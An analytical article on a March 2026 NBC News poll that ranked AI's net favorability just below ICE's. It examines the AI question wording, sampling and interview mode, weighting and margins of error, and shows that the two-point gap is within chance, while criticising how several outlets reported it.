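# The March 2026 NBC News Poll That Ranked AI Below ICE

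## What the NBC News poll asked about AI

In a national poll of 1,000 registered voters, NBC News (2026) found that 26% had positive feelings toward artificial intelligence (AI) and 46% had negative ones. This net rating of minus 20 was slightly worse than that of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Gizmodo used the comparison as its headline, *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*. Voters also answered questions about AI's risks and benefits, which political party would deal with it better, and whether they had used it.

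### Who made the poll, and when

Two firms conducted the poll. Hart Research Associates works for Democratic candidates, as well as advocacy groups, trade associations and companies. Public Opinion Strategies works for Republicans and some of the country's largest companies. Hart has been the Democratic firm on the team since 1989, according to Hart Research's *Our Story*. The poll began that year, and Public Opinion Strategies joined in 2004, according to its *NBC News/The Wall Street Journal Poll*. Pairing a Democratic firm with a Republican one makes it harder for a question that favors one party to get into the poll. It probably does less to prevent slanted questions about AI, which has critics and supporters in both parties.

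Interviews ran from Friday, February 27 to Tuesday, March 3, 2026, by phone and through an online form texted to voters. NBC released the results in installments, the first on Sunday, March 8, according to MEAWW's *NBC poll finds voters trust Republicans more on immigration, border* (2026). Angelo (2026) reported the AI ratings for Fortune the next day in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*. Figures on confidence in the Supreme Court followed on March 11, according to RedState's *How Much Confidence Do Americans Have in the Supreme Court* (2026), and figures on Israel on March 16, the date of Walker (2026), *Support for Israel Craters Among US Democrats, According to New Poll*.

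The fullest record of the poll is the toplines, the document the pollsters published with each question's wording and overall result. For instance, the toplines show under question 13 that 26% of voters picked inflation and the cost of living as the country's most important issue, but not which groups of voters picked it. The document omits question 27, with a note that the pollsters were holding it for later release. It also omits Israel, which voters rated, from the table of their feelings toward fourteen names.

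### The four questions on AI

AI came up four times, at points spread through the interview.

| Question | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Feelings toward "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence" | Very positive 5%, somewhat positive 21%, neutral 27%, somewhat negative 24%, very negative 22%, not sure 1% |
| 18 | Which party would do a better job of dealing with AI | Republican 20%, Democratic 19%, both about the same 24%, neither good 33%, not sure 4% |
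| 28 | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits or the reverse | Risks outweigh benefits 57%, benefits outweigh risks 34%, a little of both 2%, not sure 7% |
| 29 | Use of an AI platform in the past two or three months | Applies 56%, does not apply 44% |

The widely cited rating of AI comes from Question 7, in which voters rated a list of "terms, public figures, places, and groups" in random order on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. The most common rating for AI was neutral. The pollsters explained "AI" only by spelling out the abbreviation, so voters may have had different things in mind, such as chatbots, data centers, faked videos or layoffs. The question came before any other mention of AI, so the later question about risks cannot have influenced the answers.

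Question 18 asked which party "would do a better job" on each of a list of issues. Voters could also answer that the two were about the same or that neither would do a good job. On AI, a third chose neither. Gizmodo wrongly reported that a majority had found both parties inadequate. The figure exceeds half only if it includes the 24% who said the parties were about the same, and those voters could have been content with both.

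Question 28 was a forced choice between two answers, that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or that the risks outweigh the benefits. The pollsters rotated the order of the two and read out no middle answer. Only 9% of voters chose neither, by volunteering "a little of both" or by being unsure, compared with 28% who were neutral or unsure about their feelings in question 7. So some people with no strong feelings about AI must have picked a side, and the 57% who chose the risks probably include a number of them. The Washington Times (2026) paraphrased the result as a majority believing that the *costs* of AI outweigh its benefits, but the question was about risks, and a person can think a technology is risky before it has done any harm.

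Question 29 came near the end, in a list of statements that voters marked as applying to them or not. It was the only one of the four AI questions to name products (ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini). The statement applied equally to someone who tried a chatbot once in January and someone who works with one all day. Beside the 56%, the toplines print two earlier readings (53% in August 2025 and 48% in December). Public Opinion Strategies' *Timeline of Key Events* shows that both come from a different poll, the CNBC All-America Economic Survey, which the firm also conducts. Gizmodo treated the step from 48% to 56% as a rise among the NBC poll's own respondents. The notation in the toplines indicates that the earlier readings also cover all adults, while the March figure covers only registered voters, so some of the apparent jump could come from that change alone.

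### How to read the figures

Net favorability is the percentage of voters with positive feelings minus the percentage with negative feelings. For AI, it was minus 20 (26% positive, 46% negative). Because the calculation leaves out voters who are neutral or don't know the name, different sets of answers can produce the same score. In this poll, Vice President JD Vance (38% positive, 49% negative) and the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (31% and 42%) both scored minus 11, although 27% of voters were neutral about Ocasio-Cortez or did not know her name, compared with 13% for Vance.

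The 57% who put AI's risks above its benefits are 57% of registered voters, and applying that figure to all Americans requires further evidence. Many polls cover all adults instead, and the choice can move a result by a few points. Pew Research Center's *A basic question when reading a poll* gives an example from February 2017, when 39% of all adults approved of President Trump's job performance, compared with 42% of the registered voters in the same survey. Registered voters are older and whiter than the public as a whole, and nearly 40% of adults were not registered at that time.

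A subgroup is a part of the sample whose answers the pollsters report separately. The later release on Israel shows why separate figures are useful. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that 32% of all voters had a positive view of the country, but the figure was 54% among Republicans and 13% among Democrats, and hardly any group of voters was close to the average. Subgroups are smaller than the whole sample, so their figures vary more by chance.

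Press reports also tend to confuse feelings toward a person with approval of the job that person does. The two are usually close. In this poll, 44% of voters approved of the job Trump was doing as president and 41% had positive feelings toward him. The clearest case where they differed widely is Bill Clinton's second term. Carroll's *Presidential Approval vs. Favorability Ratings* used Gallup's figures to show that favorable opinion of Clinton fell from 61% in the first year of that term to 46% in the last, after the Lewinsky scandal, while approval of his work held up and was 66% at the height of the impeachment. Many Americans evidently thought less of him but still liked how the country was doing.

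Pollsters have asked people both how they feel about ICE and whether they approve of its performance. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that nearly six in ten voters disapproved of the agency's performance. NBC asked about feelings toward ICE, as it did for AI. AI holds no office and has no single job to do, so it has no approval rating, and comparing its minus 20 with somebody else's approval rating mixes two measures. Gizmodo did this when it compared AI with a president "whose current net approval rating is -19". In NBC's own data, Trump stood at minus 10 on approval and minus 12 on feelings, and only the minus 12 is comparable with AI's score.

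### What voters had in the news

*Research 101*, Public Wise's guide to reading polls, advises checking what happened just before the interviews, and a lot had happened just before NBC's.

NBC's voters rated ICE at a very bad moment for the agency, which had been in the headlines for weeks. Federal immigration agents in Minnesota had shot dead two US citizens, Renee Macklin Good and Alex Pretti, a nurse at a veterans' hospital. Montanaro (2026), in *Two-thirds of Americans say ICE has ‘gone too far’ in immigration enforcement*, reported on a survey taken soon after the killings. Enforcement operations were spreading to new cities and protests against them were growing, according to PBS News' *Poll* (2026). The survey, Marist Poll's *The Actions of ICE, February 2026* (2026), found that 65% of adults thought ICE had gone too far, up from 54% the previous June, and that 59% considered the demonstrations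 mostly legitimate protest. On March 5, two days after NBC's interviews ended, Trump announced a replacement for Kristi Noem, the secretary in charge of the department that includes ICE.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran over the weekend of February 28, as The Algemeiner's *Support for Israel, Trump Gaza Peace Plan Remains High Among US Voters* (2026) reported. The pollsters had already completed a day of interviewing. From February 28, they added Iran to the list of names and asked two questions about the military action. Apparently to make room, they asked only half of the remaining voters two other questions, on tariffs and on whether the rich and powerful are above the law. The toplines mark such changes but show none for the AI questions, which all 1,000 voters answered, about a quarter of them before the war and the rest during its first days. Latin Times noted that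 the first primaries of the 2026 midterm elections fell in the same period.

News about AI was more diffuse. Angelo described AI spreading through offices, classrooms and doctors' practices, with the big technology companies putting up to $700 billion into building it. Gizmodo listed warnings of mass white-collar unemployment, lawsuits by grieving families against chatbot companies, and local fights over data centers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was standing by a contested decision to provide its technology to the Pentagon, and calls for a boycott were growing. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had agreed to supply AI for ICE's operations, also drew public anger. For voters who followed that story, AI and ICE were connected, though the poll listed them separately.

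Any of this could have contributed to the minus 20, but the data can't show what did, because the pollsters never asked voters why they felt as they did. None of the published questions mentions AI together with jobs, electricity bills, children, war or the companies that build it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on March 30, covered work, politics and the military, and seven in ten of its respondents expected AI to cut jobs. But that poll put different questions to different people some weeks later. NBC's pollsters also didn't measure how much AI mattered to voters compared with other issues. Question 13 offered nine issues to choose from as the most important facing the country, including inflation, threats to democracy, crime and abortion. AI was not among them, and only 1% of voters volunteered an issue that was not on the list.

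## How 1,000 interviews became national percentages

NBC's pollsters interviewed 1,000 registered voters across the country and adjusted the answers so that the sample resembled the electorate. The toplines include the questionnaire and most of the counts of people interviewed by each method. They leave out where the pollsters got names and phone numbers, how many people declined to take part, and how the pollsters adjusted the answers.

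### Finding voters and reaching them

Pollsters usually find registered voters in one of two ways. They pick names at random from a voter file, a commercial list compiled from registration records, or they use random-digit dialing, in which a computer generates phone numbers and interviewers ask whoever answers whether they are registered. NBC's toplines mention neither method, and Public Opinion Strategies' page on the NBC poll covers its history and subjects but not its sampling. The firm says it uses stratified samples (a set share of interviews for each part of the electorate) in its campaign polls to mirror expected turnout, but that may not apply to a poll of all registered voters.

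The Fox News poll has a very similar design, and its pollsters describe it step by step. According to Fox News (2026), they pick voters at random from a national list from the data company Aristotle, in proportion to the number of voters in each state, and set quotas for gender and region. They call an unanswered number six times on average. A random part of the cellphone sample gets a text message with a single-use link to an online form, which includes a question to catch people who aren't paying attention. NBC's pollsters may well do much the same, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

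The missing detail about the list probably doesn't matter much. In a telephone experiment, Pew Research Center (2018) found that a poll drawn from a commercial voter file can produce results similar to those of random-digit dialing.

NBC's pollsters interviewed 620 people by cellphone and 309 through the texted form. They didn't specify how they reached the other 71 of the 1,000, but it was most likely by landline. Fox News (2026), a poll taken on nearly the same days, counted 104 landline interviews, 642 by cellphone and 258 by text. Earlier NBC polls also listed cellphone interviews without specifying how the rest were done. NBC News/Wall Street Journal (2010) listed 200 cellphone interviews out of 1,000, when landlines were still the normal way to reach people.

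The texted form is a fairly new part of the poll. For September 2024, NBC News listed 870 cellphone interviews and no online ones. A change of method can create or hide a trend, so comparisons with older ratings of Trump or ICE need care. This problem doesn't affect AI, because the toplines include no earlier rating of it.

The number of refusals matters more. If voters who ignore unknown callers and texts feel differently about AI from those who respond, the percentages are off by an amount no formula can calculate. People who distrust technology might be less likely to tap a link from a stranger, in which case the poll made AI look more popular than it is. But that is a guess, and the error could also run the other way.

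### Answering a person and answering a form

About two-thirds of the sample spoke to an interviewer and the rest read the questions on a screen. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) provides the best evidence on whether this changes the answers. Pew randomly assigned 3,003 members of its survey panel, about half to the phone and half to the web, and asked both groups the same 60 questions. The answers differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, with differences on individual questions ranging from 0 to 18 points.

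Phone and web answers differed widely on some questions, including ratings of politicians. On the phone, 19% had a "very unfavorable" opinion of Hillary Clinton, compared with 27% on the web. The gap came largely from Republicans and people who lean Republican, while Democrats' unfavorable ratings of her did not differ. Pew Research Center suggests that people soften harsh views when they have to say them to another person. Phone respondents were also more likely to answer near the middle of a scale. When asked to rate Democratic leaders in Congress from 0 to 100, 45% of them chose a number between 34 and 66, compared with 36% on the web.

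Answering online probably had only a modest effect on hostile ratings of AI. Online respondents made up 31% of NBC's sample. If they chose "very negative" eight points more often than they would have by phone, as Pew's did with Clinton, the overall figure would rise by about 2.5 points. The effect could be smaller for AI, because Pew found it mostly in ratings of politicians from the opposing party. The effect on neutral answers is a bigger concern, since neutral was the most common rating of AI. A poll done entirely online might have found fewer neutral voters and more with positive or negative views.

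Text respondents were also more negative in some later surveys, but not in all of them. CERC (2026), a research firm, compared a text-only political survey with one that mixed several methods, using the same source of voters. The text-only sample needed more adjustment to resemble the electorate, and even afterwards its respondents were more negative about civic life and less often unsure. But in a survey of an organization's customers, reported in CERC's *What’s the Benefit of Interviewers?*, 65% of text respondents were "extremely satisfied", compared with 49% of phone respondents. So there is no standard correction for the NBC figures.

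Long before it added texting to this poll, Public Opinion Strategies wrote a commentary on the Pew experiment, *Exploring the effects of interview mode on public opinion data*. It concluded that online surveys might draw more candid answers while phone surveys reached a more representative sample. Mixing the two is a compromise between candor and representativeness.

Phone and online respondents also did not always have the same answer choices. Phone respondents could volunteer answers that the interviewer never read out. For a few questions, such as the one on the 2024 vote, the toplines include an instruction to show a volunteered answer on the text version. The AI risk question has no such instruction beside "a little of both", so online respondents apparently could not choose it. This may partly explain why only 2% gave that answer.

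### The order of the questions

An answer can depend on what came just before it. A voter who has just rated Iran may feel warmer toward the next name on the list. The pollsters therefore randomized the order of the names in question 7. This doesn't remove the influence from any one interview, but it stops AI from always following the same name. They also rotated the two answers to the risk question, which addresses the tendency to favor the last option an interviewer reads out.

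The pollsters also split the sample at random into two halves, Form A and Form B, and asked some questions of only one half. For instance, only Form B rated the comedian Stephen Colbert. This makes room for more questions without lengthening the interview, but it widens the margin of error on those questions to about 4.4 points for 500 people.

Randomizing the items within a list doesn't change the order of the questions, which was the same for everyone. Before the AI risk question, voters were asked whether the country's systems are stacked against people like them and whether the rich and powerful are above the law. They then answered questions on immigration and voting, followed by question 27, which the pollsters have withheld. Someone who has just been thinking about powerful people escaping the rules may be readier to see danger in a technology that large companies are building. Question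 27 could matter more because it came right before the AI risk question. The risk question opened with "Thinking now about AI", which suggests that question 27 was about something else.

The poll accidentally contains a partial test of this. After the first day, the pollsters made room for questions on Iran by reading the statement about the rich and powerful only to people given Form B. Of the people interviewed after that change, 378 heard the statement and 375 did not, and all of them answered the AI risk question. If the statement made AI look riskier, the first group should have chosen "risks" more often. The toplines don't split the answers this way, and with groups that small, only a difference of about seven points or more would stand out from chance. Only Form B included the question on voting, so the comparison couldn't separate that question's effect from the statement's.

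Earlier questions had less chance to influence the AI rating, which came early in the poll, after questions about Trump's performance and, for half the sample, one about what unites or divides Americans.

### Weighting

No sample matches the electorate exactly. Young people, for example, are often harder to reach than older people. Weighting corrects for this by counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If voters under 35 make up 25% of the electorate but only 15% of a poll's interviews, the pollster would count each of them as 25/15, or 1.67 people, and everyone else as 75/85, or 0.88.

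Weighting makes the average more accurate but less stable, because a small number of people now count for more. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. When the weights average 1, it is roughly the average of their squares. Here that is 0.15 × 1.67² + 0.85 × 0.88², or about 1.08. Real polls usually have a higher design effect because they correct for several characteristics at once.

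Pollsters differ over which imbalances in a sample to correct. Fox's pollsters weight by age, race, education and area, and deliberately leave out party identification. ABC News includes party identification and how people voted in 2024. NBC's toplines don't mention weighting, but its pollsters almost certainly did some, since a sample put together from calls and texts is rarely balanced.

Readers can check the sample's political makeup against the 2024 election. In NBC News' toplines, 45% of respondents recalled voting for Trump and 44% for Kamala Harris, close to the actual result, which Trump won by about a point and a half. Equal shares (42%) identified with or leaned toward each party. The sample was evidently not lopsided politically, but election results can't show whether it had the right mix of people who are comfortable with technology.

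### The margin of error

The toplines state a margin of error of 3.10 points. The standard formula, which ABC News prints in its polling standards, is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / number of interviews)

With 1,000 interviews, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 3.1 points. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for a result of 50%, where the margin is largest. For the 26% with positive feelings toward AI, it becomes 0.26 × 0.74 and the margin shrinks to 2.7 points. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that about 19 in 20 such samples would land within the margin of the true figure if chance were the only source of error.

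The formula applies to a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. ABC therefore adjusts for design effects, but NBC's pollsters don't appear to. Their margins match the unadjusted formula to the second decimal place. NBC News reported margins of 3.46 points for 800 interviews in July 2024 and 5.25 points for 349 Republican primary voters that January. The margin for 1,000 interviews was also 3.10 points in 2010, when the mix of phones was very different.

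Other pollsters include the design effect in their margins of error. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.82 for an October survey of registered voters, while Marist Poll (2026) reported 1.32 in March, so it can vary a good deal even within one organization. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 1.68 for a survey whose fieldwork overlapped with NBC's. Cluverius and Castro Cornejo's *National Survey of American Adults* (2026) had a final sample of 1,000, the same size as NBC's, and reports a margin of error almost a percentage point wider.

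| Poll | Sample size | Design effect | Margin by the simple formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 1,000 | not given | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Marist Poll, March | 1,392 | 1.32 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 1,330 | 1.68 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, March | 1,000 | about 1.7 (implied by the margin) | 3.1 | 4.05 |
| Marist Poll, October | 1,289 | 1.82 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

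The adjusted margin is the original margin multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If NBC's design effect were 1.5, a figure used here only for illustration, the margin would be 3.1 × 1.22, or about 3.8 points, and the 1,000 interviews would be as precise as about 667 from a simple random sample. The main results would still hold. The 57% who put AI's risks above its benefits would remain a majority, with a range of roughly 53% to 61%. The adjustment matters more for close comparisons, such as the one between the net scores of AI and ICE, where the margin is wider than for a single percentage.

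Rounding adds a little more uncertainty. The toplines give whole numbers, so 26% could be anything from 25.5% to 26.5%, and 46% could be anything from 45.5% to 46.5%. The net score of minus 20 could therefore be anywhere between minus 19 and minus 21, even without sampling error.

### Smaller groups

The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. Voters aged 18 to 34 made up 25% of the published sample, or about 250 people. For any one percentage among them, the simple formula gives a margin of 6.2 points, twice the margin for the whole sample. With the illustrative design effect of 1.5, it would be 7.6 points. Even that may be too low, because the pollsters may have reached fewer young voters and weighted them up to 25%. If they reached only 200, for example, the formula should use 200 instead of 250.

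In an AP-NORC (2026) poll of 1,150 adults from the same month, the margin of error was 8.8 points for a group of 239 people, mostly independents. With a similar margin, a finding that half of young voters dislike something would be compatible with a true figure between about 41% and 59%. Marist doesn't publish results for groups it considers too small.

Pollsters can combine surveys to get far more people in every group. Public Opinion Strategies does this by merging each year's NBC interviews into one data set. This works only for questions the poll repeats, and the March toplines show no earlier NBC results for any of the four questions on AI.

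## Did voters really rate AI below ICE?

AI had a net score of minus 20, two points below ICE's minus 18. A gap that small could easily be due to chance in which 1,000 voters were polled. The answers behind the two scores differ by much more than two points, but some of those differences favor AI and others favor ICE.

### The two sets of answers

Voters rated both names on the five-point scale of question 7.

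| Feelings | AI | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 5% | 26% |
| Somewhat positive | 21% | 12% |
| Neutral | 27% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 24% | 9% |
| Very negative | 22% | 47% |
| Don't know the name or not sure | 1% | – |
| Net score | −20 | −18 |

Of the voters polled, 73% rated ICE either very positive or very negative, compared with 27% for AI. For AI, 72% chose one of the three middle categories. Many voters evidently have a mild opinion of AI or none at all, while a large group strongly dislikes ICE and a smaller group strongly likes it.

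ICE's positive rating was 12 points higher than AI's, and its negative rating was 10 points higher. ICE's net rating was therefore two points higher than AI's, which is the gap that made the headlines.

### Could chance explain the gap?

The 3.1-point margin of error in the toplines applies to a single percentage. A net score combines two percentages, so its margin of error needs a separate calculation. The net score is the average across all voters when each positive view counts as +1, each negative view as −1 and anything else as 0.

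The next step is the variance, which measures how widely the individual scores spread around their average. It equals the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. Squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1, so the average of the squared scores is simply the share of voters who took a side. Dividing by the number of interviews then gives the variance of the net score itself. If p is the positive share, q the negative share and n the number of interviews, the formula is

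variance = (p + q − (p − q)²) / n

For AI, p + q is 0.72 and the squared net score is 0.04, which leaves 0.68. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 2.6 points, the typical size of a chance error. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 5.1 points. The same steps give ICE a wider margin, 5.9 points, because nearly every voter took a side.

If a voter's rating of ICE is unrelated to the same voter's rating of AI, the variance of the gap between the two net scores is the sum of their variances, (0.68 + 0.91) / 1,000, and the margin of error is 7.8 points. Among all registered voters, AI's net score could therefore have been anywhere from about 10 points below ICE's to about 6 points above it. If the two scores were exactly level, roughly six in ten polls of this size would still show a gap of two points or more in one direction or the other. Establishing a two-point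 gap would take about 15,000 interviews.

The calculation so far doesn't account for the same people rating both names. If voters who like ICE also tend to like AI, a sample with too many of them raises both scores together, so the gap varies less from poll to poll. The gap would be statistically significant only if the correlation between the two ratings were at least about 0.94, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

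The published totals rule out a correlation that high. ICE had 38% positive ratings and AI had 26%, so at least 12% of voters liked ICE without liking AI. Similarly, at least 10% disliked ICE without disliking AI. At least 22% of voters therefore gave the two different kinds of rating, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.87. Even at 0.87, the margin of error on the gap would be 2.9 points, which is still larger than the two-point gap itself.

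The true correlation between people's ratings of AI and ICE is probably close to zero. NBC hasn't published a breakdown of AI ratings by feelings toward ICE, but other polls have figures for each party's supporters. *Immigration and ICE* (Navigator Research, 2026) reported that in early February ICE had a net rating of minus 83 among Democrats and plus 43 among Republicans. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported net ratings for AI of plus 2 among Democrats and plus 17 among Republicans. The parties therefore differ by 126 points on ICE but only 15 on AI. On these figures, party alone would produce a correlation of about 0.05, which would reduce the margin of error only from 7.8 to 7.6 points. People who rate nearly everything harshly would raise the correlation a little further.

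Weighting raises the margin of error again. If NBC's poll had a design effect of 1.45, as in Wave Polling and Research's *August 7–11, 2026 Poll of U.S. Registered Voters* (2026), its margin of error on the gap between AI and ICE would be about 9.4 points.

Rounding matters here too. Before the pollsters rounded the four percentages behind it, the gap could have been almost nothing or nearly four points.

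### How the ranking changes with the measure

Net favorability is only one way to reduce five categories of answer to a single number. Other ways give a different order.

| Measure | AI | ICE | Which did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | −20 | −18 | Too close to call |
| Positive | 26% | 38% | AI |
| Negative | 46% | 56% | ICE |
| Very negative | 22% | 47% | ICE |
| Average on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.63 | 2.61 | Too close to call |
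| Positive, among voters who took a side | 36% | 40% | Too close to call |

The share of voters with a positive view was 12 points lower for AI than for ICE, a difference about three times its margin of error. Only one voter in twenty felt very positive about AI. AI companies would start with fewer supporters than ICE has if they needed the public to defend them in a political fight.

The negative share measures how many people dislike something, and ICE's was 10 points higher than AI's, again well outside the margin of error. A majority of voters had negative feelings toward ICE, which was not true of AI.

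"Very negative" is the poll's closest measure of hatred, and more than twice as many voters felt that way about ICE as about AI. Several headlines were about which of the two people hate more, and in this poll the answer is clearly ICE.

The average scores the five answers from 1 for very negative to 5 for very positive. Leaving out the 1% who were unsure, AI averaged 2.63 and ICE 2.61. This reverses the order in the headlines, but the difference is much smaller than the margin of error of about 0.13. The average also assumes that a "very" answer is twice as far from neutral as a "somewhat" answer, while the net score treats the two as equal. AI ranks below ICE if a "very" answer counts for less than one and a half times a "somewhat" answer, and ICE ranks below AI if it counts for more. The poll can't settle which weighting is right, because that depends on how much strong feelings should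 count.

AI's large neutral group also complicates the comparison. Using a net score is equivalent to assuming that neutral voters would split evenly if pressed to choose. If neutral and unsure voters instead split in the same proportions as voters who took a side, AI's net score would drop to about minus 28 and ICE's only to about minus 19. But if AI's neutral voters leaned slightly positive, by about 54 to 46, AI would draw level with ICE.

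Navigator Research, a project led by two polling firms with a committee of progressive advisers, has asked about both AI and ICE, and its published results have no neutral category. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 49% of registered voters viewed AI favorably. Navigator Research put ICE at 39% that month, ten points lower. By late February, just before NBC's interviews, ICE's favorable rating had fallen to 36%, with 60% unfavorable.

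AI's rating also worsened later, to 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable in September 2026, then recovered to 46% and 45% in October, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Even the September rating was better than ICE's in February.

These figures may overstate AI's popularity. The December survey was taken online by people who had signed up to answer surveys, and they may be more comfortable with technology than the voters NBC reached by phone. Still, it is fair to compare AI with ICE within one pollster's results, and AI was more popular there.

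### ICE's ratings since 2018

NBC's pollsters had asked about ICE four times before March 2026. The first of these polls covered all adults and the others registered voters.

| Date | Very positive | Somewhat positive | Neutral | Somewhat negative | Very negative | Not sure | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 16% | 18% | 30% | 12% | 14% | 10% | +8 |
| July 2018 | 23% | 15% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 4% | +1 |
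| September 2020 | 22% | 15% | 21% | 15% | 22% | 5% | 0 |
| October 2025 | 29% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 1% | −11 |
| March 2026 | 26% | 12% | 6% | 9% | 47% | – | −18 |

ICE's positive share has stayed between 34% and 39% throughout, while the neutral and unsure group shrank from 40% to 6% and the very negative group more than tripled. Most people who had no opinion of ICE seem to have formed a bad one. The newer polls include answers given online, where people tend to be harsher, but that could account for only a few points of the change.

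AP-NORC found the same pattern among all adults. Its *About 6 in 10 think Trump has gone too far* (2026), based on interviews from February 5 to 8, reported that 32% had a favorable view of ICE and 60% an unfavorable one. In 2018 the figures were 30% and 37%, and a third of adults said they didn't know enough about the agency to have an opinion. By 2026 only 6% said that.

The latest drop in ICE's net rating in NBC's polls, from minus 11 to minus 18, may be sampling error. If the October poll also had 1,000 interviews, the margin of error on the change is about 8 points. But the rise in very negative ratings from 40% to 47% is larger than its margin, and other polls moved the same way. Cousens and Boudreau (2026), in *ICE's Aggression is Fracturing Republicans*, reported that ICE's net rating fell from minus 14 in December to minus 20 in January, after an agent shot Renee Good. Among people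 who had heard about the shooting, 58% viewed ICE unfavorably, compared with 49% of those who had not. Some of that difference may have existed before the shooting, since people who follow the news closely differ from those who don't. PRRI (2026), which studies religion and politics, asked about ICE officers instead of the agency and found that favorable views fell from 39% in September 2025 to 33% in February.

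NBC's voters rated ICE more favorably than respondents in other polls that winter. The agency's net rating was minus 24 in Navigator's late February survey and minus 28 in AP-NORC's. The questions and samples differed, and chance could explain at least part of the gap. But if NBC's voters had rated ICE as Navigator's did, AI would have finished four points above the agency, and there would have been no headlines about voters hating AI more than ICE.

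The toplines include five ratings of ICE but none of AI before March, so we can't tell from NBC's polls whether AI had been falling toward ICE's level or ICE toward AI's. If AI had already stood at minus 20 in October, it would have been nine points below ICE then. The two were nearly tied in March partly because ICE's rating had fallen so much over the winter.

ICE's ratings did not recover in the months that followed. In May, 31% of adults had a positive opinion of the agency and 56% a negative one, according to Verasight's *What people say about ICE* (2026). That survey offered seven answers, including a neutral one that 14% chose. In the fall, *Americans’ Views of ICE Grow More Negative* (Cerda, 2026) reported 35% favorable and 56% unfavorable among 5,062 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center. ICE rated worst of the 12 federal agencies and departments in that survey, and even among Republicans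 its favorable share had fallen from 72% to about two-thirds in a year.

### How the press reported the ranking

The comparison with ICE was easy to find because NBC News's toplines include a summary table that sorts the names in question 7 by net score, with AI directly below ICE. The table has no margins of error for the net scores or the gaps between them.

Angelo stayed closest to the data. The Fortune article said Americans like AI less than they like ICE, which is true of the positive shares. It also gave ICE's ratings, 38% positive and 56% negative, so a careful reader could see that more people disliked ICE than AI. The headline was less precise. It used the word "hate" and ranked AI ahead of the Democratic Party based on another two-point gap.

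Futurism said in its headline that people despise AI "Even More Than ICE". Tangermann's article, *People Really, Really Despise AI*, gave the correct net scores for AI, ICE and Trump and noted that ICE had done only slightly better than AI. But it left out ICE's positive and negative shares, so readers couldn't learn from it that ICE had more than twice as many strong opponents as AI.

Gizmodo put ICE in its headline but gave figures only for AI, not for ICE. Its only comparison was an unsourced net job approval of minus 19 for Trump, which made him look almost as unpopular as AI. In NBC's own poll, 44% of voters approved of Trump's job performance and 54% disapproved, a net of minus 10.

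Gadget Review's *Polling Reveals That Americans Hate AI More Than ICE* made the strongest version of the claim, that Americans despise AI more than "ICE agents conducting deportation raids". The pollsters named the agency but didn't mention agents or raids. Gadget Review also said that hatred of AI had deepened as use of it grew, but a single rating can't show a change in feelings. For the growth in use, both Gadget Review and *Public sentiment sours as AI faces unpopularity crisis* repeated Gizmodo's mistake of combining figures from two different polls.

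The conservative Washington Examiner's *ICE is more popular than Democrats, NBC poll shows* (2026) used the same table but compared only the positive shares, 38% for ICE and 30% for the Democratic Party. That eight-point difference is larger than chance would explain, so the headline is defensible if "popular" means viewed positively by more people. The article also said the public viewed the party more negatively than ICE. The party's net score was lower, at minus 22 to ICE's minus 18, but the gap is again too small to be sure of. Its margin of error is at least eight points, and probably more, because voters who like ICE mostly dislike the Democrats, which makes the difference between their scores vary more from sample to sample. Also, more voters had negative feelings about ICE (56%) than about the party (52%).

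ICE's 56% negative share was the highest in NBC's five readings of the agency, but the Examiner also presented the poll as evidence against the portrayal of ICE as deeply unpopular. The article made a smaller error too, giving Trump's positive share as 42% instead of 41%.

Gizmodo and the Examiner could draw opposite political lessons from the same table because ICE has many supporters and even more opponents, and looking at only one group makes the agency seem either popular or despised. Registered voters gave AI and ICE about equally poor net ratings in March 2026. More people liked ICE than AI, but more also disliked it, most of them strongly.

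## Pope Leo, politicians and Iran on the same scale

NBC News sorted the fourteen names in its published ranking by net score, and AI came twelfth. The last column below adds the "very positive" and "very negative" answers together, as a rough measure of how strongly voters felt.

| Rank | Name | Positive | Negative | Net | Neutral | Don't know or not sure | "Very" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
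| 1 | Pope Leo XIV | 42% | 8% | +34 | 36% | 14% | 27% |
| 2 | Stephen Colbert | 35% | 25% | +10 | 21% | 19% | 41% |
| 3 | Marco Rubio | 34% | 41% | −7 | 14% | 11% | 50% |
| 4 | Sanctuary cities | 33% | 43% | −10 | 18% | 6% | 51% |
| 5 | JD Vance | 38% | 49% | −11 | 10% | 3% | 68% |
| 6 | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 31% | 42% | −11 | 12% | 15% | 50% |
| 7 | Donald Trump | 41% | 53% | −12 | 6% | – | 76% |
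| 8 | The Republican Party | 37% | 51% | −14 | 12% | – | 52% |
| 9 | Kamala Harris | 34% | 51% | −17 | 14% | 1% | 56% |
| 10 | Gavin Newsom | 27% | 45% | −18 | 15% | 13% | 47% |
| 11 | ICE | 38% | 56% | −18 | 6% | – | 73% |
| 12 | AI | 26% | 46% | −20 | 27% | 1% | 27% |
| 13 | The Democratic Party | 30% | 52% | −22 | 17% | 1% | 44% |
| 14 | Iran | 8% | 61% | −53 | 28% | 3% | 43% |

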